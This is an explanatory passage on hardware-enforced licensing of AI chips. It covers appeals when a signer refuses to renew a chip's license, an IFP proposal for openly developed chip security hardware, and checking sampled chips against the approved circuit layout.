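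Published rules let an owner check the signer's reason for refusing. If the rules allow refusal only for stolen or smuggled chips, an owner with proof of a lawful purchase has clear grounds for appeal. Appeals also have to be fast, because the chip's license could expire before a decision. In the earlier examples, a chip with a 30-day license has 15 days left when the signer first refuses to renew it, and a chip with a 2-day license renewed daily has one day left. The signer could issue short temporary licenses until the appeal is decided, but a smuggler would then appeal every refusal to gain time.

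An open design would address suspicions like China's more directly than a company's denial. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a public research program of about $30 million over three years to develop chip security hardware in the open, so independent researchers could look for back doors. The hardware would let owners prove facts about how they use their chips. Enforcement would be optional, so a buyer could refuse it and still use the hardware to prove those facts.

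Publishing the design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the approved layout. A Chinese buyer could do this without trusting NVIDIA or the US government, but would still have to trust whoever held the signing keys.
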